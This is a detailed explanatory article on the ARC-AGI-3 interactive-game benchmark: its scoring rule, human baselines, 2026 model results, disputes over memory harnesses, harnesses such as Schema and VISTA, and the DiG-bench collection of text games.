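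ARC-AGI-3's private games are meant to differ in kind from the public ones, whereas CoinRun and Procgen used the same generator for training and test levels. The private games are harder for both people and AI, combine mechanics in more complex ways, and share few mechanics with the public set. The public games are meant to show what the benchmark is like, and the designers chose them partly because they are clear and fun.

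This policy is a response to experience with the earlier benchmarks. If public and private tasks are very similar, a developer can have a model generate millions of imitations, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The model then hardly needs to adapt to the unseen private tasks, because it has practised on so many similar ones. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. It cites as evidence the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly linked the numbers 3 and 6 to ARC's green and magenta, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or its colour code. This shows that the model had seen ARC data in training, but not how much that raised its score.

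The policy makes lower scores on the private games hard to interpret, because those games are both harder and less familiar than the public ones. Comparing human scores on the two sets would help separate the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity, but the foundation has released detailed records of human play only for the public games, presumably because recordings of the private ones would reveal their solutions.

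### Two kinds of overfitting

The *ARC-AGI-3* report distinguishes two ways in which a high score could overstate an AI system's general ability.

Task-specific overfitting occurs when developers know the games their agent is tested on. They may have trained the agent on those games or built a harness around them. To show how far this can go, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The foundation therefore doesn't accept scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. Keeping the test games secret is an effective remedy.

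Domain-specific overfitting occurs when developers prepare an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. They might train it on thousands of games that imitate them, or write a harness that tells it to click each type of object once and note the effect. Keeping the test games secret does not prevent this, because the preparation applies to them too, so at launch the foundation restricted its official leaderboard to general-purpose models that all received the same prompt and no special harness. A separate community leaderboard lists results for other systems.

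Early tests gave some reason to be cautious about harnesses. Researchers built the harnesses with access to only three public games, then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of TR87 but left it at 0% in BP35.

The word "overfitting" fits the second kind less well. An agent trained on imitations of ARC-AGI-3, as AdA was trained on XLand tasks, might really learn to work out the rules of an unseen game. The foundation objects that the agent's score would partly measure how much effort people had put into preparing it for this type of game, when the benchmark is supposed to measure how well a system handles problems nobody prepared it for. Such preparation is also hard to rule out, because a company that trains its models on many puzzle games for other reasons gets some of the same benefit, and outsiders can't easily check what it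 used.

### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). It compares the number of actions that an agent needs to complete a level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the current rule, under which the score for a completed level *l* is

*S_l* = min(1.15, (*h_l* / *a_l*)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. The levels must be played in order, and each has a weight equal to its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. If the agent completes *k* of a game's *n* levels, its score for the game is the smaller of two amounts:

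*E* = min( (1 + … + *k*) / (1 + … + *n*), (1·*S*₁ + … + *k*·*S_k*) / (1 + … + *n*) )

An agent's score on each game is the weighted average of its level scores, capped at a ceiling that depends only on how many levels it completed. The benchmark score is the average of these game scores over all games.

Suppose an agent completes the first three levels of a five-level game and then stops:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
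|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | – | not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | – | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 2.25 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 15% for the game. It completed 60% of the levels, but these carry only 40% of the weight, so it could have scored at most 40%. It scored 25 points less than that because it used twice as many actions as people on levels 2 and 3.

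Sources differ on whether the limit of 1.15 applies before or after the ratio is squared. The formula in the technical report applies it before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.3225, although the report's text gives the maximum as 115%. The scoring documentation squares the ratio first and allows at most 1.15 per level. *Witness* (2026), which borrows the metric for other puzzles, also limits each level score to 1.15, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that its agent earned the maximum of 115% on 62% of the levels it completed.

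The order matters because extra credit on one level can make up for a slow performance on another. Under the official rule, an agent that earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%. Under the report's formula, it could use 68% more. Under either rule, the ceiling stops extra credit from making up for an unfinished level.

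### Who sets the human baseline

The foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants tried about nine games each, with one attempt per game. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. Participants received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. The technical report gives totals of 486 participants and 2,893 attempts, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants.

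About ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the result as "Humans score 100%", which is true only in the sense that somebody finished each game. In the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished BP35. In 19 of the 25 games, at most half of the players finished, and the private games are supposed to be harder.

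These rates are biased in both directions. The foundation excluded participants who rushed through the games without much effort, as well as attempts of 30 actions or fewer, so the rates leave out some people who gave up almost at once. But players had limited time and earned a bonus for each game finished, so it made sense to abandon a difficult game and try another. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, and more patient players might well have finished more often.

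The published records also allow a rough estimate of the average participant's score. For the five public games that exactly ten people played, they show how many levels each person completed. In FT09, four people completed all six levels, and the others completed 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. The maximum scores the formula allows for those results average 46%. The average maximum is 44% for ka59, 71% for vc33, 74% for ar25 and 100% for r11l, or 67% across all five games. The players' real scores would be lower, because many used more actions than the baseline. *momom2's shortform* estimates from the foundation's graphs that people average between 40% and 80%, which is consistent with this calculation.

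The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, the baseline is the higher of the two middle values. People who got stuck don't affect it, so on late levels it describes a typical member of a small, successful group. Only three of the 13 people who played su15 got past level 4, so those three set the baseline for levels 5 to 9, which carry 78% of the game's weight. In sp80, only two people completed the last level, and the one who used more actions set the baseline.

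At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's result on each level, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules in April 2026. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which option led to the shortest solution, so the second-best result could reflect luck. The 100% limit also meant that a player who fell short of the baseline on one level could not score 100% overall, even after easily beating it on every other level. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

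### Squaring the ratio

The designers square the ratio because they think a linear score would make inefficient agents look too close to human performance. An agent that uses twice as many actions as people would score 50% on a linear scale, but scores 25% after squaring.

Momom2 objects that the squared penalty and the extra weight on late levels make the score informative only for agents that are already close to human performance. This criticism is largely right. In a six-level game, an agent that completes the first level, a tutorial, as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 1/21, or 4.8%. An agent that completes all six levels but uses four and a half times as many actions as people scores 4.9%. The scores are almost the same, even though only the second agent has worked out how to win the entire game. Publishing the number of completed levels next to the score would make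 the difference obvious.

A linear score would also be enough to penalise brute force. It would give almost no credit to an agent like the winner of the preview competition, which used over 14,000 actions per completed level. Squaring matters most for agents that use two to five times as many actions as people, many of which may have understood the game but explored it inefficiently.

To limit costs, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The agent then can't play the later levels, which carry more weight and where it might have benefited from what it had just learned. The foundation argues that the cutoff hardly changes the score, since the penalty would leave a level completed that slowly with only 4%, but this is correct only for the level itself.

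### Counting actions but not computation

RHAE counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for hours or run thousands of simulations before each move without lowering its score. The designers acknowledge that an intelligent system should also economise on time, computation, data and risk, but they chose actions as a single measure that applies to both people and machines. Counting actions penalises blind trial and error, and an agent that takes fewer actions also exposes itself to fewer dangers. ARC Prize adds that action efficiency, unlike the cost of computation, shows how much experience of an environment an agent needed.

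Counting actions rather than computation is sensible for a test of adaptation. The main question is how much evidence an agent needs before it can act well under new rules, and it gathers that evidence by acting. The slow learners in NovGrid would score practically zero, however little computation they used. The test doesn't count human thinking either.

Still, the comparison favours machines in one respect, because an agent with an accurate world model can search it for the shortest solution without using actions in the game. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* does this by writing search programs in Python, then carries out the solution in one go. The people in San Francisco had no scratch pad or computer to plan with. They also earned money for finishing games rather than for saving actions, so when they were unsure about a key, it was quickest to press it. With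 paper, more time and a reward for short solutions, they would probably have set a tougher baseline.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots the cost of a run next to its score, which gives some indication of the computation used. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the semi-private games in September 2026 cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

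The total number of actions also combines exploration with execution. An agent that experiments for 40 actions and then solves the level in 10 gets the same score as one that guesses the rules immediately but takes 50 actions to carry out a clumsy plan. A tester could separate the two by having the agent replay the level once it knows the rules. The difference between its two totals would roughly measure how many actions it used to learn them.

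ARC Prize has reported that once the best models understand a game's mechanics, they generally play about as efficiently as people, so most of the difference between low and high scores comes from whether the models understand the mechanics at all. The designers had expected models to keep using more actions than people even after learning to complete the games.

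## ARC-AGI-3 results from March to December 2026

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model it tested scored below 1%. R&D World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, and that models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored close to zero. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, though it scored 70.3% in a harness that kept less of its memory between moves. Better models and better memory therefore both contributed to the rise since March.

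### Scores on the semi-private games

The foundation now tests models in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the provider adapter uses memory features that the model's developer offers. The table gives RHAE scores for the 55 semi-private games. The table's dates from July on come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that the foundation released on 4 December.

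| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Early May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| Around 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
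| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists one score per model without naming the harness, so it is unclear which harness produced Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%. The score presumably comes from an adapter, since the model scored 81.2% in the standard harness.

Many news stories in September compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the scores come from different tests and that TNW's first story made the same mistake. In the standard harness, the best OpenAI score rose by 55 percentage points between July and September. Switching GPT-6 Astra to the adapter added another 37.

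According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation also reworded the standard test's prompt around the beginning of June to explicitly invite models to carry information forward with each action. The earliest models might therefore score a little higher today. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Fable 5, released in June, is missing from the table because Anthropic would have retained the test data, and the foundation decided not to expose its private games.

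Some current models do badly on ARC-AGI-3 despite high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the two sets of static puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model from November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same three benchmarks. A model can evidently be good at inferring a rule from examples it is given and still do badly when it has to gather the evidence itself. If the two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the standard harness, though, poor memory may explain part of the gap.

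### What the model keeps between moves

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so its only record of the game so far is what the harness sends with the new screen. Leading models also write private reasoning before each answer, and the harness determines whether later requests include it.

The official harness that OpenAI tested in July discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 frames fit within that limit. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives human baselines for the public games that total 17,135 actions, or about 94 per level. A model playing at the human pace would therefore lose the start of an average level from its history before it was halfway through.

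ARC Prize says that in its standard harness, the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter for GPT-6 Astra instead preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which replaces an overlong history with a summary.

In OpenAI's experiment, these two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, to 38.3%. The model produced only a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at every move. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so the model still scored somewhat below an average newcomer.

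The foundation's own tests of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games show a much larger effect. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every level of reasoning effort, roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each compared with $26,000 to $50,000. The rows differ in the model's setting for private reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
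| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. The model scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no private reasoning than with the standard harness and the maximum amount. When the model is set to use no private reasoning, there is presumably little or none to preserve, so most of the gain must come from how the adapter handles a long history. OpenAI turned the two settings on one after the other and reports that both helped, but it gives only their combined effect on the score.

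The standard harness also produced an odd result at the bottom of the table, where the model did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to reason in its visible notes, which the harness keeps, whereas at low effort it does some of that reasoning in private and the harness doesn't keep it.

### The dispute over harnesses

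OpenAI argues that a benchmark should use the settings people use in practice. It trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, which both ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex preserve. OpenAI therefore considers results misleading if the harness discards that reasoning.

ARC Prize replies that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard harness gives the model all the information needed to solve each game and lets it decide what to write down, and the conditions are the same for every developer. The foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. François Chollet is more conciliatory in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general-purpose settings if the developer did not create them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. He says different settings for different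 developers create "a potential parity issue", but he finds this acceptable as long as the foundation reports settings and costs clearly.

The adapter score is more relevant to the question of adaptation. The adapter adds no information about the games and preserves only what came from the model's own play. The model's weights also stay fixed, so any improvement is in-context adaptation. The people who set the human baseline could likewise remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The standard score measures the narrower skill of predicting what information will be needed later and writing it down.

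That skill is still worth measuring, and the standard harness is the only condition that is the same for all developers. The ranking changes with the adapters: Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but is slightly behind it with them. The standard harness also leaves a readable record, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the reasoning that its adapter preserves.

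How much a harness helps depends on what the model lacks. An early harness let Claude Opus 4.6 read and search files and run commands. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of TR87 but left it at 0% in BP35. In the TR87 variant, the model apparently needed only better access to its records, but in BP35 it either could not work out the rules or could not use them.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

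In the spring, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing the public games. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common ways the models failed.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but didn't work out how to use the effect to reach the game's goal. In the game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a picture. Opus 4.7 had identified the action that turns the container by its fourth step and the one that applies paint by its sixth. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored 0%.

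The models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, in which the player has to transform a symbol until it matches an object, as a version of Breakout. Once a model had settled on an analogy, it used its actions to test things that only made sense in the other game. The designers had kept recognisable pictures out of the games to limit the influence of prior knowledge, but vague resemblances were still enough to mislead the models.

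The third kind of failure followed a success in ka59, where Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleports the character. The level was simple enough for this to work. The second level required pushing objects and matching their shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered. This resembles the behavior of the CoinRun agents that learned to run to the right, because in both cases a wrong idea worked as well as the correct one in the first levels.

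Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a theory early and act on it even if it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In ar25, a game about mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

All the official scores came from the harness that discarded the models' reasoning. This may have caused some of GPT-5.5's failures, since the model tended to reopen questions it had settled, as would be expected if it no longer had its earlier reasoning. The lost reasoning is a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.7's failure in ka59, because that model kept its wrong theory across levels.

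### Astra's notes and its action counts

Stronger models describe the games much more compactly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections. Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra went further and invented a shorthand for each game. In s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, one of its notes reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, and the note gives the steps of a plan in the right order. Another note lists the coordinates of the control for each operation. In wa30, the model recorded the turn, the character's position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. These compact notes contain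 what a planner needs. Opus 4.7 had the individual facts about cd82 but no similar notation for combining them.

ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run code, and Astra built tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it started with a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and patrol movements, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

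In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These action counts include both exploration and execution, so they don't show whether the model learned the rules from less experience than people did or just carried out its solutions more efficiently.

RHAE can't reflect an advantage this large because a level score is capped at 115%, which an agent reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline ((1/0.93)² ≈ 1.15). An agent that uses half as many actions as the baseline gets the same score. Two agents can also both score 100% even if one needs twice as many actions as the other, so raw action counts are more informative than the score at this level of performance.

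### Schema: writing the rules as a program

Several groups have built harnesses that do more than preserve a model's memory. The best documented of these is *Schema*, from researchers at Impossible Research, UC Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon University, which makes the model write down its world model as a working program. The program *P* predicts what the next screen will look like:

(*ô*_{t+1}, *z*_{t+1}) = *P*(*z_t*, *o_t*, *a_t*)

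Here *o_t* is the current screen, *a_t* is the action, *ô*_{t+1} is the predicted next screen, and *z_t* holds whatever the program has to remember that isn't visible. The model works in a loop:

1. It writes or revises *P*, deciding which shapes on the screen are objects and what each action does to them.
2. The harness replays every action taken so far and reports each one for which *P* predicts something other than what happened.
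3. The harness searches inside *P* for a series of actions that leads to a target, without using any actions in the game. The target can be the end of the level, or a situation that would settle an open question about the rules.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch, it cancels the rest of the plan and returns the surprising result to the model.

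In level 3 of LS20, for example, the program predicted that a key would stay orange when the player moved it over a certain object, but the key turned blue. The harness stopped, and the model had to add a new rule.

All of Schema's ARC-AGI-3 results are for the 25 public games. The baseline is each model in its ordinary coding harness (Claude Code or Codex), where it could already keep notes and run programs.

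| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

In the official harness, which has no tools, the same four configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. With Fable 5, Schema finished all 25 games and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported a score of 98.98% in July, but they had rerun every game that scored below 80% with a stronger model and kept the better result. The later figure of 99.2% comes from one model.

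The researchers removed the parts one at a time to find out which ones matter. They used Opus 4.8 and the ten public games in which humans took the most actions.

| Version | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| No replay of past actions (step 2) | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program (step 3) | 59.2% |
| Rules in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check during play (step 4) | 52.4% |

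Checking predictions during play mattered most. In one level of LS20, the model without these checks planned as if it could use each refuelling station more than once. It continued for 42 actions after the first sign that this was wrong, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. The mistaken rule was easy to correct, but something had to interrupt the plan first. Across the ten games, 58% of the model's actions without these checks came after a prediction in the same plan had already failed.

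Another case from LS20 shows that knowing the rules isn't enough to play efficiently. In the version without search, the model entered level 5 with a program that matched all 252 recorded steps. It then planned its route by hand and needed 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model had misunderstood the game.

*Schema* also reports results on two other benchmarks, both with GPT-6 Astra. On the 21 public games of DiG-bench, where players discover hidden rules in short text displays, the harness raised the number of games won from 11 to 19 at medium effort, from 16 to 20 at high effort and from 19 to 21 at maximum effort. At medium effort, the model lost 34 lives with the harness and 96 without it, so it took fewer risks with untested ideas. The average cost per completed level fell from $4.00 to $3.40.

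MazeBench is a much longer test, with 256 connected rooms and 100 gems. In 36 hours, Schema collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms. The top 50 people on the leaderboard had a median of 29 gems and about 137 rooms. After 20,673 actions, Schema had 30 gems and the same model in Codex had 23, at a similar cost. Around action 2,600, the model learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it reached a new ice maze, added the layout to its program and found a route of 38 actions, and every step went as predicted. The harness had summarised the conversation at least 20 times in between, but the rule was still in the program.

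The researchers conclude that frontier models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use that ability. The results only partly support this. With the same harness, Fable 5 scored 13 points higher than Opus 4.8, so the model still matters a lot. GPT-6 Astra later scored over 98% on the harder semi-private games with only its adapter, which suggests that a harness that greatly helps one generation of models may add little to the next.

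### VISTA: access to every past screen

VISTA, a harness built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests that a harness can do as well at these games without writing programs. The model sees the screen as a picture and reasons in ordinary language. The harness stores every frame in its original form, and the model can call up any earlier frame, enlarge part of it or compare several. It also keeps two files of notes, one about the game in general and one about the current situation.

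With Claude Opus 5, VISTA scored 100% on the public games and used 7,302 actions, 57.4% fewer than the human baseline. With GPT-5.6 Sol it scored 99.0%. Han and colleagues started from the official harness and added one feature at a time, using GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Harness | RHAE, public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness, screen as text | 13.3% |
| Screen as a picture | 47.3% |
| More actions and time allowed | 51.7% |
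| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.8% |
| Two files of notes | 70.1% |
| Access to every earlier frame | 94.1% |
| Exact colour values on request | 99.0% |

Pictures made the biggest difference in this sequence. But when Han and colleagues gave the finished harness text instead of pictures, it did about equally well with slightly more actions, so the model could read the text grids. Pictures may have helped at first mainly because they are compact. A frame takes roughly 4,000 tokens (the units in which a model processes text) as a grid and 308 as a picture, so a model can hold many more frames in its context as pictures. If so, most of the improvement from 13% to 94% came from better access to what had happened earlier.

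The same explanation fits Schema, whose replay step checks the model's theory against its whole history. It also fits an approach by Alexis Fox and co-authors that won first place in the 2026 paper prize. Faisal reports that they gave the model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code. An agent can thus use its evidence in several ways, as long as that evidence remains available.

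Han and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that programs become harder to write as scenes become more complex. ARC-AGI-3 can't test this well because every frame is a small grid of 16 colours. They also tested VISTA with GPT-5.6 Sol on other browser games, where it beat human novices on GameWorld and the human median on ten games from AI GameStore.

The scores for Schema and VISTA are not comparable to those in the first table because they come from the public games. These are easier than the semi-private games, and developers can watch their harness fail on them and then change it. One entrant in the 2026 competition found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the score on the hidden ones.

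### Small systems built for the competition

The foundation also runs competitions for agents that developers build specifically for ARC-AGI-3. In the month-long preview competition of 2025, which used three private games, the best two entries scored 12.58% and 6.71%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. The winner was StochasticGoose, the efficient random searcher that used more than 14,000 actions per completed level. It completed 18 levels, and the runner-up, Blind Squirrel, completed 13.

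Graph-based exploration is a more orderly kind of search that builds a map with each distinct screen as a point and each action as a link from one point to another. The program goes to the nearest screen with an untried action, tries it and adds the result to the map. It needs no training and never repeats an experiment by accident. But the map records only which screen followed another, not the game's rules, so the program has to start mapping again when the next level has a new layout. Schema's program about ice, by contrast, worked in a room that the model had never entered.

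In 2026, entrants turned to language models small enough to run within the competition's limits. ARC Prize describes the three leading entries at the end of June. The top entry was "The Duck", from Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose. It uses Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, which plays by writing and running Python. When the history becomes too long, The Duck deletes the oldest messages, as the official harness does. The other two entries use Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters. They show the model pictures of the board and ask for the next action or a short series of actions. One of these entries, Reki, also uses fixed rules to stop the model from clicking on kinds of objects that have never responded.

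Faisal reports that Tufa Labs had won the competition by December with a score of 72.56%. This is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the standard harness, but the competition uses the 55 fully private games, so the two scores don't show which system is better. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

The developers' accounts suggest that much of this progress came from general models as well. In June, Tufa Labs reported that hand-made tools made The Duck worse and that its gains came from better base models and the ability to see pictures. The third-placed entry, "forge", had its best run with its extra components switched off.

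### What the saturated benchmark leaves out

Agents trained from scratch, such as AdA in XLand, adapted to new combinations of rules from the same generator used in their training. The best models in the first table did something harder by working out, with fixed weights, the rules and goals of secret games that people had designed one by one. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. Memorising the public games could not have produced these scores, because the private games share few mechanics with them. But by autumn, developers had had half a year to train models on imitations of the games, so domain-specific overfitting may have raised some of the scores. Outsiders can't tell by how much.

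ARC Prize calls the results a major milestone but doesn't treat them as proof of artificial general intelligence. It notes that the games have a narrow format, with deterministic rules and fixed goals.

Determinism makes learning much easier, because a single observation can refute a theory. Schema depends on this when it stops at the first wrong prediction. In AutumnBench's treasure hunt, a random error of −1, 0 or 1 is added to each sensor reading. If the errors are equally likely, even a program with a perfect model of the sensor would be wrong two times out of three when it predicted a single value. A harness for such a world would have to estimate how probable the whole history is under each theory, as RoleWorld does in the Mars worlds, and it would need more observations to tell theories apart.

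The ARC-AGI-3 games are also turn-based. GPT-6 Astra failed most of the minigames described earlier when they kept running while it computed, so an agent that can work out new rules may still be too slow to use them. Mistakes also do little harm in ARC-AGI-3, because a player who restarts a level loses only some actions. In the corridor with a pit next to the start, an agent that experimented as freely would die half the time.

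Each game has a fixed goal, which is hidden at first, and advances to the next level after each success. Players therefore never have to decide what is worth achieving or whether they have achieved it. A high score is also weak evidence that a model would detect that a familiar rule had stopped working, as when the yellow key no longer opened the door in NovGrid.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that can't be solved by applying known ideas.

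## Other collections of invented games: DiG-bench and AI GameStore

A new game tests adaptation only until developers and their models get used to it. For this reason, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argued in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* that tests of adaptation need a steady supply of newly made games, and described what those games should be like. Two collections from 2026 put parts of this proposal into practice. DiG-bench uses small text games with hidden rules, and AI GameStore uses adapted versions of popular commercial games. The three papers share several authors, including Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths, so they don't provide independent support for the idea.

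### What counts as a novel game

Ying and colleagues define a novel game as one in which rules, mechanics, object properties or objectives are at first unknown or hidden, or change during play. New levels of a familiar game don't qualify, and neither does a change of gravity. They set three criteria, which AutumnBench's designers later followed:

- The structure is new. The game differs so much from well-known ones that neither an old world model nor an online guide is enough to play it. Rules may change partway through, and what a player learns in one game should sometimes help in another.
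- Ordinary people can learn it. This allows a comparison with human players and rules out arbitrary puzzles.
- The collection is diverse. Some games should require a model of physical objects and others a model of what another player wants. Some should come with instructions or demonstrations and others with nothing.

The first two criteria are in tension. People find a game intuitive when it matches their existing expectations, and a language model's training data includes a lot of text about those expectations.

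The criteria rest on a theory of why people learn quickly. A player has a specific model of the current game, Ω₁, and more general knowledge, Ω₂, such as how platform games tend to work. With two levels, the player's beliefs after observations *e* are

*P*(Ω₁, Ω₂ | *e*) ∝ *P*(*e* | Ω₁) · *P*(Ω₁ | Ω₂) · *P*(Ω₂)

General knowledge speeds up learning through the middle factor. Suppose the controls in the corridor may be reversed, and a key press also misfires 10% of the time and moves the player the wrong way. A player whose experience suggests a 50% chance of reversal will be 90% sure of it after one press that goes the wrong way. A player who gives reversal a chance of 1 in 1,000 needs four such presses in a row to become 87% sure. A player who has never conceived of reversed controls will never conclude that they are reversed, which is the same gap that Ghosh and colleagues' theorem left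 open.

Ying and colleagues criticize most tests for measuring performance rather than the process of adapting. They propose three kinds of measurement. The first is to limit the number of attempts, or count how many an agent needs to reach the average human score. The second is to study where the agent goes and what it tries. In a 2021 experiment they cite, people explored the parts of a game that would reveal its mechanics, while a standard deep learning agent wandered all over the screen. The third is to examine the agent's world model by reading its program, probing its network or asking it about the rules. They concede that nobody has a good general method for the third, and that an agent without an explicit world model might adapt well. Counting attempts would also work for such an agent.

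### DiG-bench: 70 games in short strings of text

In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate rule discovery from everything else a game requires. Each of their 70 handmade games, released in August 2026, displays only a short string of characters, usually on one line. Each action is a single character, and most games offer fewer than ten actions.

The player knows that there are levels to complete and that steps and lives are limited, but not what the actions do or what completes a level. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, stepping over an underscore reverses the order of the goals.

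The public game P-21 shows how much experimenting this can take. The player has learned to build a bridge by activating a held "n", but the bridge is too short to cross the three-character-wide barrier in level 3. Many games have a "creative mode", a sandbox with the same or similar rules where steps don't count towards the level's limit. There the player finds that standing on a "~" triples the effect. By now the real level can no longer be won, so the player lets the steps run out and restarts it. This time the player carries the "~" to the barrier and builds a bridge that is long enough. The sandbox usually starts from a different position, so a player can't just copy a solution from it.

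A player wins a game by clearing every level before running out of lives. Unlike RHAE, the score doesn't depend on the number of steps, because Battleday and colleagues didn't want to penalize experiments that lead away from the goal. DiG-bench therefore measures whether a player can discover the rules within a fairly generous budget, but provides little information about how quickly.

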